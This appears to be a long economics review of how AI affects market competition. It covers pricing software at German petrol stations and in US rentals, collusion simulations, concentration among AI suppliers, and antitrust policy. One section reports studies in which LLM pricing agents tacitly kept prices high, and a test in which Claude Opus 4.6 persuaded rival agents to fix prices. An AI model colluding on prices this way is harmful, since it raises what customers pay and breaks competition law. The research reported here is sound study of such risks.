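|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $12.00 | $10.00 | 1.20 | |
| Lower cost, half passed on | $11.50 | $9.00 | 1.28 | Pay less and buy more |
| Better product | $13.00 | $10.00 | 1.30 | Pay more for something they value more |
| Softer price competition | $13.00 | $10.00 | 1.30 | Pay more for the same thing and buy less |

Company accounts look the same whether a firm has improved its product or faces weaker competition. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know how quality and the amount sold changed, and accounts don't record either.

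Italian firms provide some evidence of the cost route. *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses difference-in-differences and finds that adopting AI raised firms' profitability and labour productivity. Adopters also expected to raise their own prices by less than other firms did. This pattern is consistent with firms passing on part of a cost saving and keeping the rest, but the price result covers only expectations, and firms may not price as they expected to.

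American firms that invested in AI in the 2010s had increases in trademarks and product patents, which suggests they could also have raised markups through new products, but their markups did not rise. Most evidence on softer price competition comes from studies of pricing software.

### Firms that hire for AI pricing

A pricing algorithm is software that sets or recommends prices using data on demand, costs or rivals. It can raise markups without changing market shares, so concentration statistics may not show its effect.

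Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, used job adverts to look for pricing software across the whole US economy. They counted adverts that asked for AI skills and contained the word "pricing", and found 24,461 among 339 million adverts between 2010 and early 2024. These rose from 0.12% of all pricing jobs in 2010 to 1.61% in 2021, then fell to 1.34%. Over the same years, pricing jobs fell from 0.93% to 0.59% of all adverts, so AI may have replaced some conventional pricing staff.

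Job adverts are a rough measure of which firms use AI pricing. Uber began to automate its surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, in about 2012, but its first AI pricing adverts appeared in 2013 because engineers outside the pricing team had done the earlier work. Like other hiring records, the adverts also miss firms that only rent the software, many of which are small.

Larger and more productive firms were more likely to hire for AI pricing. Adams and colleagues compared growth between 2010 and 2023 across listed firms. The table shows the extra growth over those 13 years for each one-point rise in AI's share of a firm's pricing jobs, controlling for the firm's initial characteristics. Asterisks mark estimates significant at the 5% level.

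| | Sales | Employment | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 1.14%* | 0.88%* | 0.26%* |
| Smallest third | 0.40% | 0.18% | −0.15% |
| Middle third | 1.75%* | 0.75% | 1.19%* |
| Largest third | 3.18%* | 2.98%* | −0.20% |

Among firms that hired for AI pricing, the largest grew the most, but their markups did not rise. Medium-sized firms did raise their markups. These data therefore don't support the worry that AI pricing makes the biggest firms both larger and more expensive.

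The effect on the average firm's markup is small. A five-point rise in the AI share, about one standard deviation across the sample, was associated with a markup 1.3% higher after 13 years, or about 1.216 instead of 1.20. Without controls, the estimate is the same size but isn't significant. The regressions count each firm up to four times, once for each quarter of 2010. Because these observations are nearly identical, the result is less certain than it appears unless the margins of error account for the repetition. The markup measure also leaves out overhead, as Firooz and colleagues' does.

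Adams and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of a monopolist that uses AI to better estimate what its customers would pay. For example, a firm with a marginal cost of $8 might have 100 customers willing to pay $15 and 100 willing to pay $12. If it can't tell them apart, its most profitable single price is $12, which gives it a profit of $800 and a markup of 1.5. If software lets it tell them apart, it can charge each group the most it will pay, which raises its profit to $1,100 and its average markup to about 1.69.

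The same ability can lower the average markup. If the first group would pay $20, the most profitable single price is $20, and the second group buys nothing. With the software, the firm still sells to the first group at $20 but now also sells to the second at $12, and its average markup falls from 2.5 to 2.0. Whether the average markup rises or falls depends on how customers differ. In both cases the firm gains even though its costs, product and rivals stay the same, so a rise in markups after a firm adopts pricing software isn't enough to show that competition has weakened.

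### German petrol stations

To find out whether pricing software weakens competition, researchers need to compare markets with and without competitors. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, made this comparison for German petrol stations, where such software became widely available in 2017. German law requires stations to disclose their prices, so researchers and rival stations can see every change.

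No public record shows which stations bought the software, so the team inferred adoption from pricing behaviour, as two of its members describe (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The team measured how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and to local weather. For each station and measure, the team found the week with the sharpest break. It counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the four breaks fell within four weeks of each other. About a fifth of stations qualified, and most of the breaks came in the summer of 2017.

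Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a manager might buy it because a rival is about to close, when margins would have risen anyway. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as an instrument, reasoning that headquarters may subsidise the software for the whole brand regardless of any one station's circumstances. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

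Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, and in markets with two or three stations they rose only if every station adopted the software. In the 2020 version of their paper, Assad and colleagues found no change in two-station markets where one station adopted and a 28% rise where both did. Clark and Ershov report a rise of almost 40% in markets of two or three stations where all adopted, compared with markets where none did. They note that increases of this size match earlier estimates of the effect of coordination among petrol stations.

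This contrast is the strongest evidence that the software weakened competition. If it had mainly helped stations forecast demand or charge more at busy times, stations with no rivals should have gained too, as should stations whose rivals had not adopted it. Similarly, if a brand had introduced a loyalty scheme at the same time, the scheme would have raised margins whether or not a nearby rival had adopted the software. The main remaining doubt is that isolated stations, mostly in quieter places, may have less use for software.

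The large rise in margins causes only a small rise in prices. If petrol costs €1.40 a litre and the station's margin is 8 cents, a 40% rise in the margin adds 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 for a 50-litre tank, and raises the markup from 1.061 to 1.085. A study that used only company accounts would probably miss a change this small, but it adds up to a lot of money across millions of drivers.

### Why faster responses can keep prices high

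When two petrol stations would both earn more by keeping prices high, whether one gains by undercutting the other depends on how quickly its rival reacts. Suppose each sells 5,000 litres a day at a margin of 10 cents, making €500 a day. If one cuts its price by a cent and sells 8,000 litres a day, it makes €720, or €220 more. Once its rival notices, a price war costs the station €400 in lost profit. If the rival takes three days to notice, the station gains €660 before the price war and ends up €260 ahead. If the rival takes an hour, the station gains only about €9 and ends up about €391 worse off, so it has no reason to cut its price.

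Assad and colleagues found that in markets where all stations had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise. Part of this result follows from the method, because the team used faster responses to rivals as one sign of adoption. The method does not explain the difference between cuts and rises, which fits the idea that software discourages undercutting.

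Prices might also rise without this kind of retaliation. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay's *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* studies online retailers of over-the-counter drugs that changed their prices at very different speeds. In its model, a retailer with slow software knows that a faster rival will react to any price it sets, so it gains less by cutting its price, and both end up charging more. The model predicts this even if only one of them has fast software. In Germany, margins did not change where only one of two stations adopted pricing software, so this mechanism doesn't seem to explain the petrol results.

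Maymin (2026) argues in *Markets are competitive if and only if P ≠ NP* that firms often fail to collude because they can't tell whether a rival has cheated or demand has simply changed, a problem that can be computationally very hard. More capable AI would make cheating easier to spot, as would more transparent prices, which regulators usually favour because they help customers. The proof concerns markets with many products and hidden changes in demand. Petrol stations post their prices on a sign, so undercutting is easy to spot without much computation, and the German results owe more to speed than to computing power.

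### Learning algorithms in simulated markets

Assad and colleagues couldn't examine the stations' software, so they don't know whether the programs learned to avoid price wars or followed rules that people wrote. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello, uses simulations to test whether programs could learn this unaided.

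They used Q-learning, a simple method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program has 15 prices to choose from. It remembers what it and its rival charged last time and keeps an estimate of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. Usually it picks the price with the best estimate, and sometimes it tries another at random. After each round it updates its estimate. With typical settings, the rule is

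new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit now + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

Suppose both programs charge a high price and earn 5 each round. Because the rule counts next round's profit at 95% of this round's, earning 5 forever is worth 5 ÷ 0.05 = 100. One program then tries a lower price. It earns 8 this round, but its rival cuts its own price in response, and the program's best estimate from there is only 95. If its estimate for the low price was also 100, it falls to 0.85 × 100 + 0.15 × (8 + 0.95 × 95), or about 99.7. The program then returns to the high price because that estimate is now higher, without having been told to cooperate or having exchanged messages with its rival.

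In the simulations, pairs of programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would make over competing firms. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, the other cut its price in response, and both then gradually raised their prices again over the next few rounds. The share of the extra profit fell to about 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

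The simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. The programs also learn slowly. In the main version, they needed an average of about 850,000 rounds to settle, or 24 years at one price change every 15 minutes. Calvano and colleagues point out that a vendor could train a program in a simulation before selling it. But the program would then face rivals and customers unlike those it had trained on, and what it had learned might not carry over.

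How a pricing program learns also affects the prices it sets. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes compared programs that update their estimate only for the price they just charged with programs that also work out what the other prices would have earned. The first kind often settled on high prices, while the second ended up much closer to competitive ones. It is hard to know which kind is more common because most commercial suppliers say little about how their software works. Clark and Ershov report that suppliers describe programs that train on past data, keep learning from each sale, and run without human intervention at most of their customers.

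Better software can even make a cartel harder to sustain. Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker modelled firms that use AI to forecast demand. Good forecasts help colluding firms pick the most profitable price, but they also tell each firm when demand is about to be strong, which is when undercutting is most profitable. To prevent undercutting, the firms have to charge less at those times. Customers can therefore pay less than they would if the firms forecast badly. The theoretical work as a whole shows that pricing algorithms can raise or lower prices, which is why the German comparison of one adopter with two is so important.

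### Rental-pricing software

The other main test comes from the American rental market, where the concern is that many competing landlords use the same program. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the owners of apartment buildings. If the software uses data from competing landlords to advise each of them, it can coordinate their rents even though they never speak to one another. Competition lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. Clark and Ershov count more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023.

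*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, uses records of which buildings used pricing software. It finds that the software made rents respond more to the market. Buildings that used it raised rents more in booms and cut them more in slumps than other buildings in the same area. A building that lets 90 of its 100 flats at $1,500 a month takes in $135,000. If the software recommends $1,450 and that fills six more flats, the building takes in $139,200, and both the owner and the tenants gain.

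So a researcher who studied only a boom would conclude that the software raises rents, and one who studied only a slump would conclude that it lowers them. Calder-Wang and Kim also found that rents were higher where more buildings used the software, even in buildings that did not use it. This is consistent with coordination among landlords, because when those who coordinate raise rents, others can charge more too. It could also mean that the software spread fastest in cities where rents were about to rise.

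To separate the two, they estimated how tenants choose between buildings and tested whether the observed rents fit better with each owner maximising its own profit or with owners who use the same software maximising their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better, and on that basis they estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the average rent of a flat priced by the software. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated about $70 in December 2024. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would otherwise have been, and the nearly threefold difference is a sign of how uncertain that is.

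The two studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. The petrol study has a clean comparison between markets with one adopter and markets with several, but it relies on guesses about who adopted. The rental study has better data on who adopted, but it relies on a model to infer coordination. Both find the largest effects where competitors adopt together, and this pattern distinguishes weaker competition from ordinary gains in pricing skill.

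### Language models that set prices

Large language models don't need the decades of learning that critics say other pricing algorithms would need to coordinate, because their training already includes a great deal of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first released in 2024, Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer put pricing agents based on ready-made models into a simulated market similar to Calvano and colleagues'. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. The researchers also examined the agents' written plans and found that efforts to avoid price wars helped keep prices high.

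Two prompts that both set long-run profit as the agent's goal, but with slightly different emphasis, led to noticeably different prices. This makes the result less reliable as a forecast, because real firms will word their instructions in many ways. It also means that a manager could raise prices by accident with a phrase that seems harmless.

Later tests let the agents communicate. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), Kushal Agrawal and colleagues had language models act as sellers in a simulated auction market. Sellers that could message each other colluded more, and some models were more prone to collude than others. In February 2026, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, reported on a simulation in which agents ran competing vending-machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6, told to make as much money as it could, persuaded its competitors to agree on common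 prices.

That last case is ordinary price-fixing by email, and a company could reduce the risk by checking what its agents write to competitors. The silent coordination in Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer's tests leaves no such message. The tests also used a market with a handful of sellers and customers who followed a fixed formula. Real customers can wait, shop elsewhere or use an AI agent to look for a better price, and a new seller can enter when prices are high. These simulations leave most of that out, so they are better evidence that language models can coordinate than of how much they would raise prices in a real market.

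## Competition among the suppliers of AI

Small firms that rent AI avoid the fixed cost of building it, but they depend on a supplier. If the $2,000 subscription in the earlier example cost $6,000 instead, a firm would need annual costs of $200,000 to break even, up from about $67,000. A café would cancel, while the increase would be negligible for a large retailer. A supplier with no rivals could charge each customer nearly as much as the AI saves them, so users would gain little from adopting it.

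Athey and Scott Morton's *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* sets out a research agenda on how market power among AI suppliers affects prices, wages and industry structure in the rest of the economy. In their model, firms buy AI from abroad, so part of what they save leaves the country as fees.

### Why a few providers might win

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the market for large AI models could end up with very few sellers. Training a model is a large fixed cost. The computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. Running a trained model costs much less, and one model can write code, edit text and give health advice, so a provider can spread its training cost over many industries.

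Spending on computing power for leading models has about tripled each year. If developers together earn $6 billion a year after running costs, and a leading model costs $1 billion a year to develop, the market can support six equal developers. If development costs then triple each year while earnings double, it can support four the next year and two the year after. Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or earnings will grow faster.

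Search engines and social networks offer a comparison for AI. Many companies entered those markets, most lost money, and one or two survived. AI models have similar economies of scale, and users are similarly slow to switch. Network effects are weaker, because a ChatGPT user gains little when someone else joins. But AI has a feedback loop that those platforms lacked. A developer with the best model can use it to speed up its own research and extend its lead, as long as further progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

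Another concern is vertical integration, where one company operates at several stages of production. Google designs chips, runs a cloud service, trains models and builds them into Gmail. Microsoft and Amazon have invested in model developers that buy their cloud services. A company that owns something its rivals need can charge them more or serve them last. Integration can also cut costs, and the OECD's *Executive Summary of the Roundtable on Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* lists both effects.

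Korinek and Vipra describe a risk of concentration, but the market was already becoming more competitive when they wrote. In their first draft, from September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, and observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Küsters and Kullas also warned in 2024 that a single winner might take the market, but in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets* (2026) they find that competition between models is notably stronger than they expected.

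### Rivalry between models

The number of companies developing language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Over the same period, the OECD's quality-adjusted price index, which tracks the price of a given level of performance, fell by nearly 80%, or about half each year. The number of developers with a model that offers the best performance at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually holds that position for only a few months.

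Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed every model sold on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch models by changing one line of code. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks and fell by 96% in a year. Newer models from other companies took about four-fifths of the lost share, or two-thirds under a different definition of a leading model. In programming, a leading model's share halved in nine weeks, while in role-play this took seven months, and in translation the share did not decline.

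Quality-adjusted prices on OpenRouter fell by about 70% a year, almost entirely because cheaper or better models arrived. Developers rarely changed the price of an existing model. A firm that pays $1,000 a month for one model could therefore get the same quality for about $300 a month after a year, but only if it switches models.

Switching models has a fixed cost, which puts small firms that have built a model into their own systems at a disadvantage. Suppose it takes 40 hours at $50 an hour to test a new model and adjust the software around it. A firm that saves $700 a month by switching recovers the $2,000 in about three months, while a firm that spends only $50 a month and saves $35 needs almost five years. A small firm that just subscribes to a chatbot avoids this problem because the provider usually moves subscribers to its newest model.

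OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) also uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, where the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still put over 90% of their use through a single model. The paper also finds that new versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions of Sonnet. This seems to conflict with Zhang, Zhang and Xu's finding that rivals take most of the share a model loses. One possible reason is that Demirer and colleagues looked at the immediate response to particular releases, whereas Zhang, Zhang and Xu followed models for a year. Customers may upgrade within a brand first and leave it later.

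### Open models as a limit on prices

Some developers publish their models so that any company can run them. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these open models limit what the owner of a closed model can charge, even if few customers switch. Suppose an open model would cost a firm $300 a month, the closed one is worth $200 a month more because it makes fewer mistakes, and switching would cost the equivalent of $100 a month. The closed provider can then charge up to $600 a month. If a better open model halves the quality gap, the limit falls to $500. If the closed provider makes switching harder, the limit rises. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* notes that switching can become harder even while prices fall, because each provider has its own way of connecting models to other software.

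For a long time, few customers switched to open models despite their lower prices. Demirer and colleagues found that open models handled less than 30% of the text on OpenRouter, even though they were about 90% cheaper than closed models of similar measured ability. By July 2026, however, closed models from the four leading US developers accounted for only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), although their total use was still growing.

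Their share of spending is probably much higher. In mid-2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill), and open models cost $0.23. If those prices still held, and all the other traffic went to open models, 23% of the traffic would account for about 70% of the spending. Measured concentration therefore depends heavily on whether it is based on traffic or spending.

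Estimates of how strongly buyers respond to price also differ. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, compares models and finds that a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5–0.7% more use. This comparison hides much of the effect of price because expensive models are usually better. Demirer and colleagues compared companies that sell access to the same model, using day-to-day changes in their prices, and found that a 10% lower price raised use by a little over 10%. The second method is more reliable because the product is the same, though it captures only short-run responses.

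### Evidence from consumers' cards

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on switching, using credit and debit card records of 174 million US consumers from January 2021 to April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one of the four main services, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Nearly all of them had plans costing $30 a month or less.

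OpenAI had about five-sixths of the two companies' paying customers, since 2.4% of consumers paid for its products and 0.5% paid for Anthropic's. The market is very concentrated, but Egan and colleagues find little sign of lasting market power. Only 20% to 45% of a provider's subscribers were still paying a year later, a smaller share than for many other subscriptions, and switching rose when companies released major new models. Paying for several services at once became less common as each service became able to do more, which suggests that customers increasingly treat them as substitutes.

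Low retention alone would not prove that providers compete, because people who cancel may stop paying for AI altogether. Egan and colleagues therefore estimated a model of demand that separates consumers' taste for AI in general from their taste for a particular provider. The taste for particular providers was much weaker, and consumers were very sensitive to price. They conclude that providers will have little pricing power unless one of them offers quality that the others can't match.

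These data cover consumers and leave out company contracts. Switching is easier for a person, who can cancel a chatbot in a minute, than for a manufacturer that has connected a model to its stock records and has to test a replacement first. But Chase's card data suggest that small firms often buy AI much as consumers do, so the results may describe small firms better than large ones.

Consumer use of AI is becoming somewhat more concentrated. The combined share of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rose from about 85% in 2025 to 91% in 2026, according to *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the economic consultancy Fideres. Customers can switch often among three services even as smaller ones disappear.

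### Cloud computing and chips

Model developers need computing power, which they mostly rent from cloud companies. The combined share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google in cloud infrastructure rose from 61% to 63% between 2023 and 2025, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports the firm's newest figures:

| Share of cloud infrastructure spending | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
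|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The three leaders now have about 61% of the market. SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI, has 3%, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave have 2% each. These shares give an HHI of roughly 1,370, below the 1,800 threshold US agencies use for a highly concentrated market.

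Ownership of computing power for AI has become more concentrated. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Customers also find it hard to leave a cloud provider. The OECD notes that providers charge fees for moving data out, which can penalize leaving, and that they attract new customers with free credits.

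Chips are by far the most concentrated stage. Nvidia has about 90% of the market for AI chips and a profit margin of 75%, some 20 points above its nearest competitor's, according to Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese news report on the challenges to Nvidia. A 90% share gives an HHI of at least 8,100. If the margin counts only production costs, a chip that sells for $30,000 costs about $7,500 to make, so its price is four times its cost. Part of this markup pays for research, and part reflects a shortage, since cloud companies are expanding faster than chip supply.

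Nvidia's software, CUDA, also protects its position. Küsters and Kullas note that AI researchers have built their tools around it, so a customer who changes chips has to rewrite a lot of code. Even so, Google and Amazon now sell their own chips, and AMD's quarterly data-centre sales have more than doubled to $6.7 billion. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that Chinese manufacturers have over half of their home market, although Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. Many start-ups hoped to compete in chips for running finished models, but Chen (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition*, reports that Nvidia's dominance is spreading there too.

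Expensive chips raise the price of AI for everyone, but by a smaller percentage than the markup on the chips. If chips account for a quarter of what a provider charges for its model, competition that halved chip prices would lower the model's price by 12.5%, assuming the provider passed on the whole saving. By comparison, better models and more efficient software have recently cut quality-adjusted AI prices by about half each year.

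### How supplier power could reach users

The simplest way for AI suppliers to use market power is to raise prices, but so far the price of a given level of quality has fallen fast. Firms' bills can still grow without any use of market power, because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots. If the price per token falls by 80% and an agent uses 20 times as many tokens, the task costs four times as much. A more serious concern is that developers may be selling too cheaply to recover their training costs. If so, prices could rise once some of them run out of money.

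A supplier can also favour its own products or chosen customers. Google and Microsoft have built their models into email and office software that millions of firms already use, which gives customers less reason to try a competitor's model. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, and Korinek and Vipra point out that this put them ahead of their rivals. Renting AI tools doesn't make competition more equal while only some firms can rent them. These examples don't include estimates of how much business the other firms lost.

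The US Federal Trade Commission found similar risks in partnerships between cloud companies and model developers. According to the OECD's summary of the Commission's 2025 study, these deals could make it harder for developers to change cloud provider, and they give the cloud company technical and business information that others can't get. A cloud company that trains its own models could use that information against its partner.

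Finally, a supplier can enter its customers' markets. Suppose a model costs its developer $4 per client to run and an accounting firm pays $10 for it. If the developer opens its own accounting service, with the same other costs and the same markup of 1.2, it can charge less:

| Per client | Independent firm | Supplier's own service |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Other costs | $40.00 | $40.00 |
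| Total cost | $50.00 | $44.00 |
| Price | $60.00 | $52.80 |

Customers save $7.20 because they no longer pay one markup to the model's developer and another to the accountant. But the independent firm loses clients even if it does the work equally well. The developer could also raise the $10 fee to weaken the firm further, unless the firm can switch to another model.

The clearest examples of such entry are within the AI industry. Microsoft began developing its own models while it was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and Google and Amazon sell chips that compete with Nvidia's while buying many from Nvidia. There is much less evidence for users in other industries, such as retailers and accountants. A platform like the Chinese one that rents AI tools to its sellers has more scope to compete with them because it also controls their access to customers.

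## What competition policy can do and what the evidence supports

A firm that adopts a better tool often grows because it serves its customers better. The retailer in the earlier example installed software, cut its price from $10 to $9 and won customers from its rivals. Fining the retailer for its size would punish it for lowering its price and discourage other firms from investing. But if the regulator waits and the rivals close, the retailer could put its price back up to $10 or press suppliers not to deal with newcomers, and the regulator would have fewer competitors left to protect.

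Competition law in the United States and the European Union targets conduct instead of size. It allows a firm to become dominant by being better than its rivals but prohibits it from shutting them out to stay dominant. These two kinds of conduct are often hard to tell apart in practice, and some policies depend on the distinction much more than others.

### Pricing algorithms

Rules against coordinated pricing largely avoid the dilemma, because a firm can use a better tool without aligning its prices with its competitors'. The harm from coordinated pricing is also the best documented. Margins at German petrol stations rose only where local rivals had also adopted pricing software. Estimates of how much landlords' shared software adds to rent range from $25 to $70 a month.

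Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, applies only if firms have agreed with one another. Firms that charge similar prices because they watch each other do not violate Section 1. To infer an agreement, courts look for further signs, such as firms acting against their own interests. In a hub-and-spoke case, where the firms share a supplier, the plaintiffs have to show an agreement among the supplier's customers, known as the "rim".

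In July 2026 the Third Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, applied this test to casino-hotels in Atlantic City. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels continuously fed private data on prices and occupancy into one pricing program and charged the recommended rate about 90% of the time, and that rates rose even as occupancy fell. A lower court had dismissed the case, partly because the hotels signed up at different times over 14 years and could override the software. The appeals court revived it after considering only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. It has not yet tested the evidence.

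A year earlier, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels that used the same vendor's software. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case in April 2026. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, see a potential conflict between the two rulings. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the rulings are mostly consistent, because the Las Vegas plaintiffs did not allege that the software pooled the hotels' confidential data. Arnold & Porter's reading is more convincing, since the Ninth Circuit noted that its analysis might change if the software had shared such data.

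The litigation over rents has gone further, and in November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would stop RealPage from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage could still train its models on such data once it was at least 12 months old, but could not model areas smaller than a state. It would also have to remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts. Year-old data can help a landlord forecast demand, but it doesn't show what a nearby building will charge this week. The settlement would therefore keep much of the software's benefit while removing the most likely means of coordination.

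Several landlords have also settled with the government. A proposed settlement published in the Federal Register (2025) would bar Greystar from using software that relies on competitors' sensitive data. Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States* reports that another landlord agreed to pay $7 million in penalties.

In October 2026 a federal court also approved settlements worth nearly $360 million for renters (Strupp 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). They cover people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software between October 2018 and November 2025. If coordination added $25 a month, tenants of a flat let for all 85 months would have overpaid by about $2,125. The settlements could fully repay that amount for only about 170,000 flats, before legal fees. Greystar alone manages several times as many, though not all of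 them used the software. If the estimate is right, the payments may be a weak deterrent. The companies deny wrongdoing, and a RealPage lawyer told ProPublica that its use of data had lowered rents.

At least four states have written their own rules on algorithmic pricing, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* and, for New York, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Arnold & Porter Discusses Algorithmic Pricing Bans* (2025).

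| State | What the law restricts | Effective date |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Rent-setting algorithms for homes | 15 December 2025 |
| California | Pricing tools in any industry that use competitors' data, if they form part of an agreement or if someone coerces a firm into adopting the price | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Software that uses competitors' private data to recommend rents | 1 January 2026 |
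| New Jersey | Similar rent-setting software, and providers that use it to coordinate landlords | 1 July 2027 |

These laws would probably not have reached the German petrol stations. Petrol prices are public, so a ban on using private data would not apply. California's law covers competitors' data more broadly but still requires an agreement or coercion. According to the OECD, European law similarly requires some communication and mutual commitment, and it allows companies to adapt to what they see their competitors doing.

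A government could instead limit how fast prices change, because fast reactions make undercutting unprofitable. In the earlier petrol example, a station that undercuts gains €220 a day until its rival responds, then loses €400 in a price war. If the law allowed one price change a day, the rival would respond the next day, and undercutting would still lose €180. Undercutting would become profitable only if stations had to hold their prices for two days. Western Australia requires stations to fix their prices for 24 hours, but David Byrne and Nicolas de Roos found in 2019 that stations in Perth still learned to coordinate on higher margins. Slower pricing therefore does not guarantee competition.

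Other state laws cover sellers' use of personal data to set prices for individual customers. Maryland has restricted this in large food shops and grocery delivery since October 2026, and New York requires sellers to disclose it. Connecticut and New Jersey will ban some forms from mid-2027. The evidence of harm is weaker here. In the earlier example of customers willing to pay $20 and $12, the second group could buy only because the software distinguished between the groups. Such rules may also be easy to avoid. Maryland exempts some promotional offers, so a shop might set a list price of $20 and send selected customers an $8 coupon.

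### Mergers and partnerships

Merger control lets an authority stop a large firm from buying a start-up that might have competed with it or that supplies its rivals. The 2023 US guidelines presume harm if a merger raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either takes it above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Spotlight* (2026), Canada's draft guidelines use the same thresholds.

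That presumption rarely catches the purchase of a start-up. A merger raises the HHI by twice the product of the two market shares, so a firm with 30% that buys one with 1% adds only 60 points. If the start-up has no sales yet, the HHI doesn't change. The authority then has to show that the start-up would probably have become an important competitor, which is hard to predict. Many small deals also escape review. US law generally requires advance notice only of deals worth more than about $130 million. In 2024 the EU's highest court stopped the European Commission from reviewing deals referred by member states that had no power to review those deals under their own laws.

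The best evidence on acquisitions of potential competitors comes from medicine. Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma estimated in 2021 that 5.3% to 7.4% of the drug-company acquisitions they studied were "killer acquisitions", in which the buyer shut down a competing project. These deals clustered just below the size that requires notifying the antitrust authorities. The result supports closer scrutiny of small deals but not a general ban, since more than nine in ten had some other purpose. It may not apply to AI, where a buyer can more easily build the acquired product into its own.

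Partnerships are harder to fit into merger law than acquisitions. The OECD warns that a minority stake or an exclusive cloud contract can give a large company influence over a developer without acquiring it. It considers existing merger rules generally adequate but suggests that authorities look more closely at access to data and incentives to innovate. British regulators treated Microsoft's hiring of most staff at the AI developer Inflection as a merger, then cleared it in 2024. In 2025 they decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI fell outside merger law. ICLE points out that partnerships also give new developers the money, customers and computing power to challenge larger companies. There is too little evidence on how partnerships affect firms that use AI to justify a presumption for or against them.

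### Data access and portability

If a large firm predicts demand better because it has more data, its competitors may struggle to catch up however good their software is. Governments can require the large firm to share some of its data or to let customers take their own data elsewhere. An entrant may not need much, because each extra piece of data improves predictions less than the one before. But a firm that has to share its data has less reason to collect it.

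Open banking is the most useful real-world test of data-sharing rules. It lets customers tell their bank to send their transaction records to another bank or a financial technology company. Britain has required its largest banks to comply with these requests since 2018. A lender that can see a café's daily takings can judge the café's credit risk without having held its account for years.

*Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry*, by Tania Babina, Saleem Bahaj and colleagues, examined the 49 countries that had adopted open banking policies. Investment in financial technology companies rose after adoption. In British data, open banking helped small businesses form new relationships with technology-based lenders.

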